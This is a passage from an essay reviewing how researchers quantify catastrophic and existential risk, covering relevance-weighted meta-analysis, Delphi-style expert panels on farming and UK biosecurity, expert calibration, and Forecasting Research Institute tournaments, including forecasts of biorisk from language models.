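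Shackelford and colleagues expect recalibration to be especially useful where evidence is sparse, and say it may be the only option when no study is completely relevant. They have in mind a lack of studies on one species or habitat when there are studies on others, so recalibration may not suit existential risk as well as this suggests.

Some questions about catastrophic risk have also been studied many times with differing results, such as whether masks slow the spread of a disease. *Could interactive meta-studies of scientific research improve decision making?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a prototype that lets users choose which studies of masks and Covid-19 to include. Its developers also asked 15 acquaintances to imagine governing an island that had just detected an unknown virus, and showed them three invented studies of masks. Thirteen of them gave the studies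 unequal weight, for reasons such as sample size and how similar the participants were to the islanders. The prototype could only include or exclude a study, so recalibration would have suited these respondents better. The post warns, as Shackelford and colleagues do, that users may pick studies until they get the answer they want.

Dynamic meta-analysis can't show whether a policy makes human extinction less likely, because there is nothing to weight. The number of human extinctions is zero both with the policy and without it, so the response ratio is 0/0 and can't be calculated.

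The obvious way round this is to use events that have happened, such as past pandemics, and give them low relevance weights. For independent studies, the recalibrated average is

Σ(cL/v) / Σ(c/v)

where c is each study's relevance. If every study gets a relevance of 0.1, the 0.1 cancels out, and the average is the same as if every study had scored 1. The confidence interval doesn't widen either. A user who thinks that all the evidence is nearly irrelevant therefore gets exactly the same answer as one who thinks that all of it fits perfectly. Relevance weights can say that one study is more useful than another, but not that all of them are a poor guide.

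A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the results that go into it. Humanity has survived every pandemic so far, so any weighting of past pandemics gives an average of zero extinctions. We can learn very little from that average about a pandemic worse than any of them.

Measurements can still answer part of the question. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, and more observations would improve the estimate. But the probability of an existential catastrophe also depends on how likely civilisation is to collapse after such an impact, and that probability has to come from a model or somebody's judgement.

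## Structured expert elicitation, from farm practices to biological security

When researchers have to rely on expert judgement, structured elicitation at least gives them a fixed way to collect it. Many use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score and comment anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a professor.

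The exercises on Californian farming and British biological security, in which Shackelford took part, set the experts quite different tasks.

### How the farmland panel scored compost

The 23 panel members in *Evidence Synthesis as the Basis for Decision Analysis* were academics, agricultural consultants and staff of The Nature Conservancy. On average, nine or ten of them assessed each pairing of a farming practice with an ecosystem service, using only the California synopsis.

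After the first round of scoring from 0 to 100, the organisers used the median scores to assign each practice to a category. A practice is "likely to be beneficial" if its benefits score is between 40 and 60, its harms score is below 20 and its certainty score is at least 40. Compost qualified for crop production, with medians of 50 for benefits, 10 for harms and 75 for certainty. A certainty score below 40 would have put it under "unknown effectiveness", regardless of the other two scores.

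In the second round, the assessors compared their own scores with the medians, read one another's comments and said whether they agreed with the category. If at least 33% disagreed, the assessors scored that pairing again. The organisers call the 33% threshold arbitrary, but they set it before the assessment began, so they could not adjust it to keep a result they liked. TERRA had no comparable step for settling disagreements among its volunteers.

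Shackelford and his colleagues then used the 42 pairings with enough certainty to rank the practices by multiple-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several criteria and adds up the weighted scores. For compost and crop production, the calculation was:

- Benefits: 50 / 90 = 0.56, where 90 was the highest benefits score
- Harms: (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.90
- Average of the two: 0.73
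- Multiplied by certainty: 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.55
- Divided by the best practice's result: 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73

Adding slurry was the best practice for crop production, and compost had 73% of its priority. With equal weights for cost and every service, cover crops ranked first overall and compost second, at 0.96. The panel had judged cover crops "likely to be ineffective or harmful" for crop production, but they did well enough on most of the other criteria to rank first.

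The ranking partly reflects how much research exists. By default, a practice scores zero for any service without usable evidence, but 0.5, before the final scaling, for a service on which it certainly has no effect. Hedgerows were the best practice for one service but scored only 0.35 overall because they had usable evidence for that service alone. Users can replace the zeros with 0.5, which moves compost into first place.

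Agreement among the experts also didn't guarantee a sensible answer. Seven of eight assessors agreed that compost was "likely to be beneficial" for biodiversity, but when Shackelford and his colleagues looked back at the studies, they found that the evidence was skewed towards plants of no conservation concern. They could find this problem because the panel had worked from published summaries that anyone can reread, which is probably the best feature of the method.

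### Eighty questions about biological security

Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) wrote *80 questions for UK biological security* to provide a research agenda for the British government's 2018 biological security strategy. The strategy's definition of biological security covers harm to people, the economy and the environment, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so it includes ash dieback, a tree disease, as well as pandemics. Much of what it covers falls far short of a global catastrophe.

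A panel of six invited 59 experts in April 2019, and 41 joined. Most came from universities and government agencies. They consulted another 168 people and proposed questions, which the organisers reduced to 450 by merging those that overlapped. In June, 32 participants voted anonymously for the best 10% of questions in each category they knew well. Only eight voted in all six categories, and each category had about 17 voters on average.

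In July, 35 participants met in Cambridge for a day. They discussed the questions in small groups, reworded or cut many of them, and graded those that remained gold, silver or bronze. In the final session they demoted 11 gold questions and promoted 11 others, which left 80. Unlike the farmland panel, they made the final choices face to face, so participants could defer to the most senior or most confident person in the room.

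The farmland panel assessed existing evidence, whereas the biosecurity experts judged what evidence the country should try to get. The organisers gave the biosecurity experts no summary of the literature and relied on the researchers present to notice when a question already had an answer.

Each question was supposed to be answerable by a realistic study and to have a factual answer that didn't depend on value judgements. Some of the final 80 don't obviously meet these criteria, such as "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" (knowledge that could enable harm) and one about what principles the UK should adopt for newly created species. Months before Covid-19 appeared, the participants chose a question about how to carry out quarantine and get people to comply. Several questions concerned pandemic influenza, but none mentioned coronaviruses. With 80 questions on such a broad subject, a few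 were bound to look prescient.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on whom they invited. For example, no participant specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. They are confident that a similarly diverse group would reach similar results, but they haven't tested this. Participants in such exercises also tend to prefer general questions to specific ones, although the facilitators tried to keep a balance. More seriously for the study of catastrophic risk, the exercise had no special step for finding neglected questions about unlikely but very damaging events. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a future workshop could appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view. This seems worth trying, because a vote on priorities will tend to favour dangers that many participants already recognise.

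The Covid-19 solution scans had a more modest purpose. A long list of possible measures can help a government notice options it has overlooked, but it doesn't show which ones work. Somebody still has to find and assess the evidence for each measure.

### Checking the experts

Neither the farmland panel nor the biosecurity group estimated the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody scored their members on questions with known answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that validating quantitative judgements without such questions is "nearly impossible".

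A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In one established method, Cooke's classical model, organisers mix the questions they care about with calibration questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Experts who do better on the calibration questions get more weight in the final estimate. According to Hanea and colleagues, these weights usually give better-calibrated and more informative results than equal weights. Credentials and peer recommendations are no substitute, since researchers have found no correlation between either and how well people judge uncertain facts.

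The farmland team could have tested whether the assessors' certainty scores meant anything by withholding some trials from the synopsis and asking the panel to predict the results. The biosecurity exercise can't be tested this way, because no observation could show whether a question belonged in the top 80.

Calibration is much harder for catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biological attacks with cyberattacks, for which experts can consult decades of incident reports. Sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that the base rate is effectively zero, and experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

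### The argument over putting numbers on existential risk

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 66 sources with estimates of this kind. They found that 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence.

Beard, Rowe and Fox rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness and how easily a small research group could apply them. No method did well on all four criteria. They thought the field should use Delphi and the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") more. In IDEA, experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons openly and then make new private estimates, which the organisers combine without requiring a consensus. Beard, Rowe and Fox rated such methods above individual opinions and ordinary surveys for rigour,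 but judged them harder to carry out.

They were less keen on weighting experts by past accuracy. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and there is no obvious way to tell whether good short-term forecasters will also be good at long-term forecasts.

Even getting experts to answer can be difficult. David Manheim, whose unpublished work Beard, Rowe and Fox describe, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed to other catastrophic natural events and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be sufficient. Manheim got useful answers from people who would otherwise have dismissed the question, but an interviewer who argues with experts may also change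 what they believe.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum welcomed the review but wanted more attention to severity, and split the probability into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(collapse or worse, given that event)

Suppose nuclear war had a 1% chance of starting this year and a 10% chance of causing civilisation to collapse if it did. The annual probability of collapse from nuclear war would then be 0.1%. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis can help us estimate the chance of war, but not the chance that war would lead to collapse, which depends on how well the survivors cope.

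Baum also argued that easier methods generally give worse results, and that decision makers only sometimes need a probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but said that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this with evidence that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of the people who had published estimates mentioned doing any.

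Baum is probably right about choosing between measures against a single risk. If screening orders for synthetic DNA is cheap enough, a government can require it without knowing whether the annual risk of an engineered epidemic is 0.1% or 1%. Dividing a budget between pandemics and asteroids is harder without numerical estimates, and setting such priorities is one of the main reasons Beard, Rowe and Fox give for wanting them.

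### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), neither involving Shackelford, provide some checks on judgements of this kind. In the first, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

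FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

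The gap between superforecasters and experts varied by risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens at 1%, slightly above the biorisk experts' 0.85%. The estimates may have been so close because both groups could start from the same history of epidemics.

The headline figures should be treated with caution because of both the sample and the wording of the questions. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader in the discussion under FRI's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement give existential risk high priority. Another reader cites a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in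 percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but even a small fraction of it would matter when the estimates in dispute are 6% and 1%.

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

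Combining the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Individual forecasters were less accurate than both a forecast of no change and an extrapolation of the current trend. The group median was slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast but did not beat the trend extrapolation.

FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Giving the better forecasters more weight would therefore do little to settle whether the risk of extinction is closer to 6% or 1%. Short-term accuracy may still predict long-term accuracy, but testing that will take decades. The next batch of questions can't be scored until 2030.

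### Forecasting epidemics that AI might enable

FRI's second project was about large language models and biological risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That death toll is a hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe in Shackelford's bibliography.

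The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent didn't expect that until after 2030, but the researchers found that an existing model had already reached that level. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, which the researchers tested in April 2025.

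The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also safeguards against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Nobody has tested these estimates against outcomes.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a 2026 follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes something closer to a calibration test. Another organisation, Active Site, had randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models, and given them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 superforecasters and experts what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

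| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Virologists made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant either.

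Respondents in the earlier study underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, but here they overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% was conditional on AI doing well on the test, so it may overstate the danger of AI reaching that level. However, the trial used models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about the stronger ones released since.

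The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, even though AI had already reached the level at which the earlier panel's estimate rose to 1.5%. This suggests that forecasts of the risk if AI reached some level are a poor guide to what people will believe once it does, although the two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

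The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After 65 of the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions, their median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. Some of this consensus may reflect learning from the trial, but people also move towards a group's answer when they see it, even if the group is wrong.

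Researchers who model AI risks now use some of the same techniques. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines the IDEA protocol with simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question the experts' reasoning. It also includes a simulated Delphi study in which language models play the experts. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in simulated experts, but some worried about the lack of evidence that this approach works. The problem of checking simulated experts against real outcomes remains unsolved, and checking them against human experts is not much easier when groups of those experts disagree.
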